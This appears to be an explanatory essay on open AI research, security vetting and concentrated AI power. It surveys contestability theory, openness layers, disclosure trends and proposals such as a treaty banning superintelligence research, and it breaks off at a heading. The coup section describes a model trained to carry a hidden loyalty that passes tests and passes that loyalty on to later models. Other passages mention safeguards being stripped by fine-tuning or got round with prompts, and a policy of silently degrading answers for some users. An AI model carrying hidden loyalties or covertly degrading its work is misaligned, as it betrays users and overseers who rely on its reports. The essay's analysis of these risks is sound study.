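# Open AI Research and Security Vetting: Keeping Concentrated AI Power Contestable

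## What contestable AI power means, and what publication and vetting control

Open AI research means publishing how AI systems work, and sometimes the systems themselves, so that people outside the organisation that built them can study, use and improve them. Security vetting means checking research for security risks before publication, people before they get access, or models before release. Both affect who holds power over AI, because few organisations build the leading systems. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities working alone produced one, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). OpenAI accounted for 19 of the models, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. AI power is concentrated when a few firms, officials or states hold AI capability that others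 can neither match nor check.

Publishing AI research can make concentrated AI power easier to contest, but it can also help people who would do harm. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train a powerful model for a tenth of the usual cost. This is foundational research, meaning a general method rather than a finished model. If the laboratory publishes it, universities and small companies can build models they couldn't afford before, and outside scientists can test whether the method works and whether it makes models less safe. But a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group can use the method too. That makes it dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. If the laboratory stays silent, it keeps the method from dangerous users until somebody else finds it, and it also keeps a tenfold cost advantage over every competitor. Because silence serves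 both safety and profit, an outsider cannot tell which one motivated the laboratory.

The example is close to a real case. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes DeepSeek's models as rivals to proprietary Western systems at significantly lower cost. DeepSeek let anyone download and alter R1, but a company with different interests could have kept the same model to itself.

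### Contestability in economics and in politics

Contestability is the degree to which outsiders can examine, challenge, rival or replace whoever holds a power. The term has separate histories in economics and political philosophy.

The economic theory goes back to Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, and to a book he wrote with John Panzar and Robert Willig the same year. It concerns how potential competitors restrain a firm's prices. If one firm supplies a whole market and charges 12 for something that costs 10 to make, a newcomer can enter, sell at 11 and take the customers. When the incumbent cuts its price in reply, the newcomer sells its equipment and leaves with its profit. An incumbent that foresees this will keep its price near 10 even while it is the only supplier.

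The argument works fully only if entry and exit are perfectly costless, which is how Baumol and Lee define a perfectly contestable market in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*. They offer it as a standard for ideal market behaviour, and few real industries come close. According to the student revision site Learn Economics, Baumol also required that incumbents and newcomers have access to the same technology. A laboratory's decision to hide its training method is enough to break this condition, and publishing the method restores it. Exit is still costly, however, for a newcomer that must spend money on computing and cannot recover it.

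Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that someone is kind and never does. In his view, power over people is acceptable only when those people share control of it equally. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains that elections provide only part of that control, because a majority can use its votes to dominate a minority. Pettit therefore wants democracy to be "contestatory" as well, with institutions such as courts and ombudsmen through which citizens can contest proposals and decisions, including ones with strong majority support.

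Pettit's theory of democracy is about states, but the same worry applies to companies. If a laboratory alone decides who may know about a powerful method, and answers to nobody for that decision, everyone the method affects depends on the laboratory's goodwill.

An industry can pass the economic test and fail the political one, or the reverse. Three equally strong laboratories might compete hard on price while members of the public have no way to question what any of the models did to them. A single dominant laboratory might have no rivals but still open its records to auditors and its decisions to appeal. The tests also depend on access to different things. Rivals need the training method, the code and the chips, while critics need test results, records of failures and enough access to the model to check claims about it. A laboratory can therefore keep its training method secret and still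 be open to challenge. It can also release a finished model and remain very hard to question.

### The layers of openness

The laboratory with the cheap training method has options other than publishing it or keeping it secret. Nobel and colleagues argue that the labels "open" and "closed" come from open-source software, where openness depended mostly on access to the source code, and that they fail for AI because different parties control the separate components of a system. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by eighteen people from laboratories, universities and civil society groups, also treats openness as a spectrum. For each component, it helps to know what an outsider gains from access and whether the laboratory can withdraw it.

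**Ideas and papers.** Readers of a paper learn that something is possible and why it works. They can check the reasoning for mistakes and build on the result, and nobody can make them forget what they learned. But papers seldom contain enough for readers to repeat the work.

A **training recipe** is the practical detail that a paper often leaves out: the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, the settings, and the attempts that failed. Having it saves a rival months of trial and error. Like an idea, a recipe can't be taken back once it is out, but a laboratory can publish the idea and withhold the recipe. In the example, most of the tenfold saving might come from the recipe.

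Nobel and colleagues distinguish inference code from training code. Inference code runs a finished model and shows how it processes its input, which helps outsiders judge what the model could do in theory. Training code governs how the model learns, and it lets outsiders replicate the original result, verify it and perhaps improve on it. A developer can delete the public copy or change the licence for later versions, but people who have already downloaded the code keep their copies.

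**Data.** Outsiders with access to the training data can check it for bias, copyrighted work and illegal material. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset; outsiders could hardly have searched a closed one. Even an open dataset can mislead, because its makers often filter it with unpublished models. Developers have reasons to hide data. Authors have sued OpenAI over copyrighted training material, and the French company Mistral cited competition in the field as its reason for not disclosing the data behind one of its models. As with code, withdrawing a dataset does not remove existing copies.

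**Weights** are the billions of numbers that hold what a model has learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, study it from the inside and alter it without asking permission. This is called an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that the developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). Users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese users allegedly put them to military purposes anyway. Open-weight models are also less open than the name suggests, because users who lack the training data and code cannot rebuild them from scratch.

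**Paid access.** Most people reach a closed model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Customers can test how the model behaves and build products on it, but they cannot look inside it. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, which makes this layer largely reversible. The same control weakens outside scrutiny, because the developer can change the model between tests. Structured access is the general term for letting people use a model or result under conditions without handing it over.

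**Computing.** Chips and data centres let their user act on everything else in the list. Google keeps its own AI chips and rents out time on them, and Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power by Stanford HAI's count. The owner of rented computing can end the arrangement at any time, and publication does not change who owns the machines.

Nobel and colleagues add two more components that matter for political contestability. The first is the records of a system in use, such as monitoring logs and audit trails, which show how a model behaves outside the laboratory. Software developers rarely count these records as part of openness. The second is people, who take their knowledge with them when they leave.

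As a rough rule, a laboratory can cut off a service it supplies but cannot recall anything outsiders can copy. Any check meant to prevent harm from papers, recipes, code, data or weights therefore has to come before release.

### Vetting manuscripts, people and models

Pre-publication review is the vetting of a manuscript or result before it becomes public. The clearest recent case is at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, although the purpose there was commercial. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to still be able to contribute to the wider field.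 According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which relays the same report, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. These are former employees' accounts, reported second-hand. If they are right, the review blocked the kind of findings critics need, and a security review could do the same unless somebody outside can see the reasons for its decisions.

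Vetting people determines who may learn or handle something at all. Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, nationals of many countries must get a government certificate before starting postgraduate study or research in subjects that could help someone build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Officials judge the applicant and the proposed work before any results exist.

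Vetting a model means examining the finished system. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published an account of the tests in December 2024. Nobel and colleagues describe the access OpenAI gives such institutes as strictly controlled, so the examiner works on terms the company sets.

Each kind of vetting misses some risks, as the cheap training method shows. Examiners who tested the laboratory's new model might find nothing unusual in it, because the danger lies in how many other people could now build one. A manuscript reviewer would catch the method in a paper but not when an engineer takes it to a new job. Much could leak this way. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. It found that of the researchers and advanced engineers who left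 DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Contracts and trade-secret law limit what they may take with them, but a withheld method that escapes this way reaches other leading companies well before it reaches a university or a regulator. Vetting people controls who enters the laboratory, but not what they may publish afterwards.

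### How the laboratories moved from publishing to withholding

For most of the 2010s, the large laboratories published freely. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

OpenAI broke the habit in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released larger versions in May and August, and the complete model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was a staged release, in which a developer restricts access to a model at first and then widens it in steps. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI published a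 detailed paper and sold access through an API, but never released the weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, but did not say how much each mattered to the decision.

DeepMind's 2025 embargo marked a similar turn. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher there who told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..." The change may have hurt DeepMind's hiring position. Zeki's founder says it coincided with a fall from about twelve researchers and engineers hired for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The staff whom Nolan interviewed also blamed low morale and rivals' offers of cash and stock, so the publication rules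 are at most one cause among several.

Counts of conference papers are weaker evidence of the same trend, and they can't include research that companies never wrote up. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than before, possibly because companies now publish mainly what no longer gives them an edge. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), whose data end in 2022, looks at funding instead of authorship and also finds a decline after 2020. It suggests that companies moved to faster outlets such as preprint servers, which would mean they changed where they published rather than publishing less.

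Developers now share less about how they train notable AI models. Stanford HAI reports that in 2020 about as many notable models came with open-source training code as with no training code. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and made the code open source for 4. The most common form of release was an API, used for 45 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still use a model's hardware and performance to estimate how much computing went into it. The sample is a hand-picked set of important models, not a census, but it covers the systems that raise concerns about concentrated power.

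Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Those three numbers overstate the swing. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit their own reports for the first time, which produced much of the rise, and in 2025 they rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Scores for companies assessed in both of the last two years give a somewhat fairer picture, and most of them fell too:

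| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The new indicators may explain the small drops, but they can hardly explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. IBM scored 95 under the same rules, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal if it chooses to.

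The release of model weights has not tracked the release of information about the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in January 2025 that its closed approach may have put it "on the wrong side of history", and in August OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 on the 2025 index, below the average for all the companies. Anyone could download their models, but the public knew little about how they were made or what people were doing with them.

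## The case for vetting and withholding research

The case for withholding research begins with the fact that a laboratory can publish a withheld method later but cannot recall one it has published. Waiting therefore keeps both options open while nobody knows how dangerous the method is. This argument alone would justify little more than a delay. Supporters of stronger measures add that one malicious user could cause a catastrophe, and that methods for building dangerous systems spread more easily than defences against them.

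Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, learning that a nuclear chain reaction is possible could set a capable physicist to work on one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts are dangerous.

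The recipe for the cheap training method from the previous section is a data hazard. The method also poses an idea hazard, because once a laboratory announces that a tenfold saving is possible, every competitor knows that searching for it will pay off. A laboratory that publishes the idea but withholds the recipe therefore removes only part of the risk.

### How one user could be enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

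His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could ask other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, but few would listen. If he explained the danger, he would spread it. A government could close the physics departments, but it could not give its reasons in public. Some of the excluded students would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would find it independently.

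The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

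Suppose a method lets any of a million people cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is about 63 per cent. If only a thousand people have the method, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Vetting is attractive because it shrinks the group without anyone having to identify the dangerous member.

Bostrom considers changing people's minds less promising. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause a catastrophe, might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause one with a future technology. If that number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the residual helps only in the few cases where it brings the residual below the number required.

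Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and he thinks that stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For instance, researchers could avoid using lasers to enrich uranium, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. Censorship seems to him "at best a stopgap measure", because others can rediscover what a censor hides. Full protection against something like easy nuclear weapons would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. He treats this surveillance as a drawback to weigh against the danger and does not claim to have settled whether it would be justified.

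The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has seen no data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, hacking or other commonly cited threats. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for general policy. The missing trend does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns inventions nobody has made yet. But without a trend, a reviewer has little basis for estimating how likely a black ball is, and therefore how much ordinary research is worth giving up to avoid one.

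Attackers can use a published method as soon as they understand it, while defenders may have to repair every vulnerable system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical computer systems against AI-assisted attack. But they expect a dangerous period before then, and think some weapons, possibly biological ones, may remain too hard to defend against. Their argument is a forecast about technologies that mostly do not exist yet.

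### How openness changes a race

Publishing a method can also be dangerous when no reader means harm. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could push well-meaning developers into taking risks. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them are close to the leader. In a close race, the leader cannot pause to make its system safe without losing its lead.

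Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls for a system that otherwise works. With a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still finish first. If open publication has cut the lead to three months, it must choose between adding the controls and keeping its lead. Developers face the same choice if safety measures slow a system down. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

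Bostrom acknowledges that openness has benefits. He expects nearly every form of it to help in the short term, because useful techniques spread faster and cost less. Outsiders may improve safety more than performance, because a developer can easily overestimate how safe its system is, whereas tests soon show if it has overestimated what the system can do. He also argues that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and that developers who expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners on safety.

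He therefore reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Beneficial in the near term, but risky late in a race because it brings competitors closer |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, provided they do not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may speed up |
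| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

On this view, a developer could publish its early work and stop as advanced AI approaches. Bostrom himself notes that if a developer can stop sharing at the critical moment, its openness today does not guarantee that it will share the benefits later, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness. A lead also gives a developer time to be cautious, but the developer may use that time to pursue profit or military advantage instead. Withholding research therefore makes the race safer only if the leading organisation is careful, and secrecy makes that harder for outsiders to judge.

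### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting algorithmic secrets

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treated protecting a lead in AI as a matter of national security. He argued that AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027 and that the United States had to stay well ahead of China.

He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having about ten times as much computing. Export controls could limit the chips China buys, but a spy who brought home the methods would undo much of the controls' effect.

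A current model's weights lose their value as better models replace it, so a thief gains most by waiting for a more powerful one. But laboratories are already discovering the methods for building that model, which is why Aschenbrenner argued for acting at once. He expected the most valuable secrets to be ways of training models after useful internet text ran short. If those methods leaked, guarding the finished weights later would come too late.

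He considered the laboratories' security hopelessly weak against a determined state. He wanted them to start with the kind of secrecy trading firms use to protect their strategies, including closer vetting of staff and limits on who may know what. He expected them to need security clearances, isolated data centres and direct government help later. Scher and colleagues class his as a plan to race ahead while slowing opponents.

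Aschenbrenner recognised that superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. He expected the US government to take charge of the work and thought this safer than leaving it to the head of a private company, because officials answer to a chain of command, courts and a constitution. But courts and legislators can check only what they know about. When only cleared staff know the most important facts about a programme, courts and legislators have to rely on the officials they oversee to inform them.

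### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Aschenbrenner wanted one country to win the race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, regard a bid for such dominance as dangerous in itself. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want rival powers to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead, and all states to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They call this cooperation nonproliferation, by analogy with weapons of mass destruction, and divide it into three parts.

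Under **compute security**, governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat as they treat uranium. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories and stop smuggling. Chips could be built to report their location, and officials would verify that obsolete chips had gone out of use.

**Information security** protects the weights of the most advanced models from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider threats from a laboratory's own employees, some of whom might leak weights for ideological reasons. They admit that developers would have to balance tighter security against productivity.

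**AI security** covers the finished system. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse suspicious requests. AI developers would similarly check who their customers are, watch for misuse and train models to refuse harmful requests.

All three parts of the strategy apply to chips, weights and services, so scientists could keep publishing much of their work. This makes the strategy far less intrusive than a ban on research, but it leaves published methods uncontrolled. If somebody publishes a way to train a model with a hundred chips instead of ten thousand, a terrorist group that cannot buy ten thousand may no longer need them.

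Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that gained a "strategic monopoly" through AI could reshape the world on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. This would let governments capable of such sabotage check each other, but it would not help a citizen or a scientist whose own government misuses its controls.

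### A treaty to ban research towards superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. In a 2026 conference version, they present the treaty as one way to carry out a public call, signed by tens of thousands of people, to prohibit superintelligence.

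The draft first limits computing. It prohibits training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for training with more than 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, an equally capable model would need about an eightieth as much computing, and the same chips could train it in nine days. A sudden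 advance would be worse, because inspectors would have no warning. By the same estimate, the Transformer alone saved as much computing as about two years of ordinary progress.

#### What the ban covers

Four kinds of work count as restricted research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the computing it needs
- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to evade the limits on computing
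- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. Officials would divide restricted research into controlled research, which researchers could pursue under monitoring, and banned research. States would have to prevent their citizens from doing banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it, or help others do it.

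#### Who decides

A technical body would sort the research through a division with a representative from every member state. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would oversee the body. The council would appoint the body's director-general, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

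Scientists could ask the division to clarify or change a boundary. But the same division that set the boundary would consider the request, and the provisions on research include no appeal to an independent court or panel.

#### How inspectors would check

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports from people who stumbled on something banned. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, whose own governments could watch. Officials would also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum and would be free to speak despite any confidentiality agreement.

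Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the research depends on relatively few people. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A large secret project would probably attract notice, but they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might not, especially if they were working on an entirely different approach.

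Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed unanimously. The United States and China are the council's only members, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Both remain free to use their intelligence services, so disputes over the most important violations might rest on one government's secret evidence and the other's denial.

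#### The power it creates

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they warn, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

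The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, or unreachable by current methods, the treaty would create surveillance powers immediately without delivering the benefit. Joint control by the US and Chinese governments would restrain each from cheating the other, but it would give less protection to a researcher whom both wanted to silence.

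### Recognising dangerous research in advance

The case for restricting research starts from a claim that is easy to accept, that some knowledge is too dangerous to publish. Restriction programmes also need an authority that can identify that knowledge before the damage is done, and this is the weakest step in the case.

Bostrom's urn shows the difficulty, because in its original form nobody knows a ball's colour until it is drawn, so nobody could avoid the black one. Bostrom therefore gives the balls different textures, which offer some clue to their colour. The critics dispute whether research offers any such reliable clue. In his paper on openness, Bostrom observes that basic AI research usually has no particular application, because its purpose is to find methods that work on many problems.

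The Transformer is a hard case for vetting because the 2017 paper presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. The MIRI draft permits research on specific applications unless it advances general capabilities, so a reviewer in 2017 would have had to predict from translation scores the systems that others built on the design years later. A reviewer who blocked every paper that seemed to have as much potential would also have blocked many that led to no important advance.

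When dangerous papers are rare, even a good reviewer can stop far more harmless papers than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 papers in 10,000 are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly stopping 5 per cent of the rest. The reviewer stops 9 dangerous papers and about 500 harmless ones, and misses one dangerous paper. If a single release is enough for a catastrophe, as the argument for secrecy supposes, the missed paper may defeat the purpose of vetting. If it isn't, stopping 500 harmless papers is harder to justify.

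Scher and colleagues partly accept the point. They write that before a new AI is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do, so they propose restricting whole categories of work. Officials then wouldn't have to spot the one disastrous paper. But these categories include most research that makes AI cheaper, and that research also lets universities and small companies compete. Officials would still have to decide when an improvement is large enough to count, and outsiders would struggle to detect a mistake in either direction.

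Officials face Szilard's dilemma too. If they explain exactly why a paper is dangerous, they may be telling readers what to look for, but if they refuse, the scientist has to take the decision on trust.

Dangers are easier to foresee when someone has already described them. A company that makes DNA can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, and examiners can test a finished model for known dangerous skills. A new training method doesn't match any known danger, so an authority that wants to stop it has to guess what other people will build with it.

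## The case for open research as a check on power

Supporters of open research worry less about a stranger misusing a published method than about the few people who hold an unpublished one and could use it to take or keep power.

In a 2017 email, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit, two of its founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised this worry about Elon Musk, another founder. They wrote that Musk could become a dictator "if he chose to" by controlling the company that controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. An essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes this as one form of AI dictatorship, in which a company becomes too powerful for anyone to regulate, compete with or resist. In another form, a state controls the strongest model and uses it for surveillance.

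Some people who favour restriction also fear concentrated power. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and urges caution about releasing powerful models, warned in a January 2026 essay that democracies need AI tools to counter autocracies but could turn them on their own citizens. He also warned that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human*).

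### How a small group could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could enable a coup. They start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse an order, warn the public or change sides. Once AI can do their jobs, the dictator no longer needs their consent.

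A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. If a president orders human soldiers to arrest the legislature, some may disobey, but robots built to follow the president's orders will obey.

Somebody inside a laboratory could train a model to serve them secretly while appearing to serve everyone. The model might pass its tests, and ministries and the armed forces might start using it before anyone noticed. If the laboratory then used it to help build the next model, it could pass on the hidden loyalty to that model.

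Exclusive access is the mechanism most relevant to the dispute over publication. A few executives or officials might have far better AI than anyone else for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Davidson and colleagues think this becomes more likely once AI can do AI research, because the leading laboratory could then improve its systems much faster than its rivals. Its leaders could cite security as a reason to keep the best system to themselves. They could use it to break into a country's military systems, or to develop new weapons without employing potential whistleblowers.

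All of this is a forecast. It depends on AI that can replace soldiers and senior officials, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a limited kind of openness. They want developers to disclose what their systems can do, what rules the systems follow and how the company uses its computing power. They also want several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no leader has them alone, and auditors to search models for secret loyalties. They do not ask developers to publish model weights or training methods, and they call for strong information security because anyone who can tamper with a model unobserved can plant a secret loyalty in it. A reader could accept their account of the danger and still support vetting dangerous research, provided that more than one body holds the result.

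The broader case for publication needs further arguments. Its supporters offer four, and each calls for a different kind of openness.

### Outsiders find errors that insiders miss

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, makes the first argument in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If AI might threaten the whole species, he says, more of the best researchers should be studying the threat.

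Suppose a laboratory's safety test has a flaw that any one competent reader has a 2 per cent chance of noticing. If 20 colleagues check the test, the chance that at least one notices is about 33 per cent. If 200 people check it, the chance is about 98 per cent. The calculation treats each person's judgement as independent, which overstates the colleagues' chance, because people who designed a test together tend to share the assumption that makes it fail.

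Research on how to train large models is a good example. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to use most of it to make the model larger. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training over 400 models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found mistakes in one of Hoffmann's estimates, using data they had reconstructed from a chart in the paper because they didn't have the original.

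Besiroglu's group needed only a published chart to check earlier results, whereas Hoffmann's group needed DeepMind's computers. Hoffmann's correction also showed every reader how to get a stronger model from the same computing budget. A reviewer who approved the paper to get the error fixed would also have spread that capability.

Errors in a company's rules can be easier to correct. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers learned of the policy and objected, and Anthropic reversed it. If it had stayed secret, they couldn't have objected, and some might have published results without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately made the model's answers worse. To prevent this, Anthropic had to disclose the rule, but not how it trains its models.

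### Defenders need what attackers may already have

A hospital that runs old software has to find and repair its weaknesses before a criminal uses them. If only the criminal has an AI system that finds them, the hospital will probably lose. In *Plural AI*, an interview from November, Ramez Naam (2026), a technologist and novelist who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, therefore calls wide access the best tool for helping defenders secure their own sites. He expects software defence to have the advantage in the long run but intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders install repairs. Keeping model weights secret has not stopped many current attackers, who, according to the interview, use closed commercial models and get round the safeguards with carefully worded prompts.

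The case for open research is strongest when restrictions exclude people who need protection. Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* reports that when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to very few organisations, which used the model to find vulnerabilities. Xataka also reports that the US government barred people who were not US citizens, including Anthropic employees, from using the commercial model Fable 5. A volunteer in Portugal who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on would be excluded from both models.

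But the volunteer needs a tool that finds the flaws, and perhaps help fixing them. A paper on how to train such a tool is of little use to someone who cannot afford to train it. The argument therefore supports giving many more defenders access to finished models, which a developer could do without publishing weights or methods. It supports publication only where nobody can draw up a good list of defenders in advance, or where defenders cannot trust the company or government that keeps the list.

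### Rivals can enter only if they know the methods

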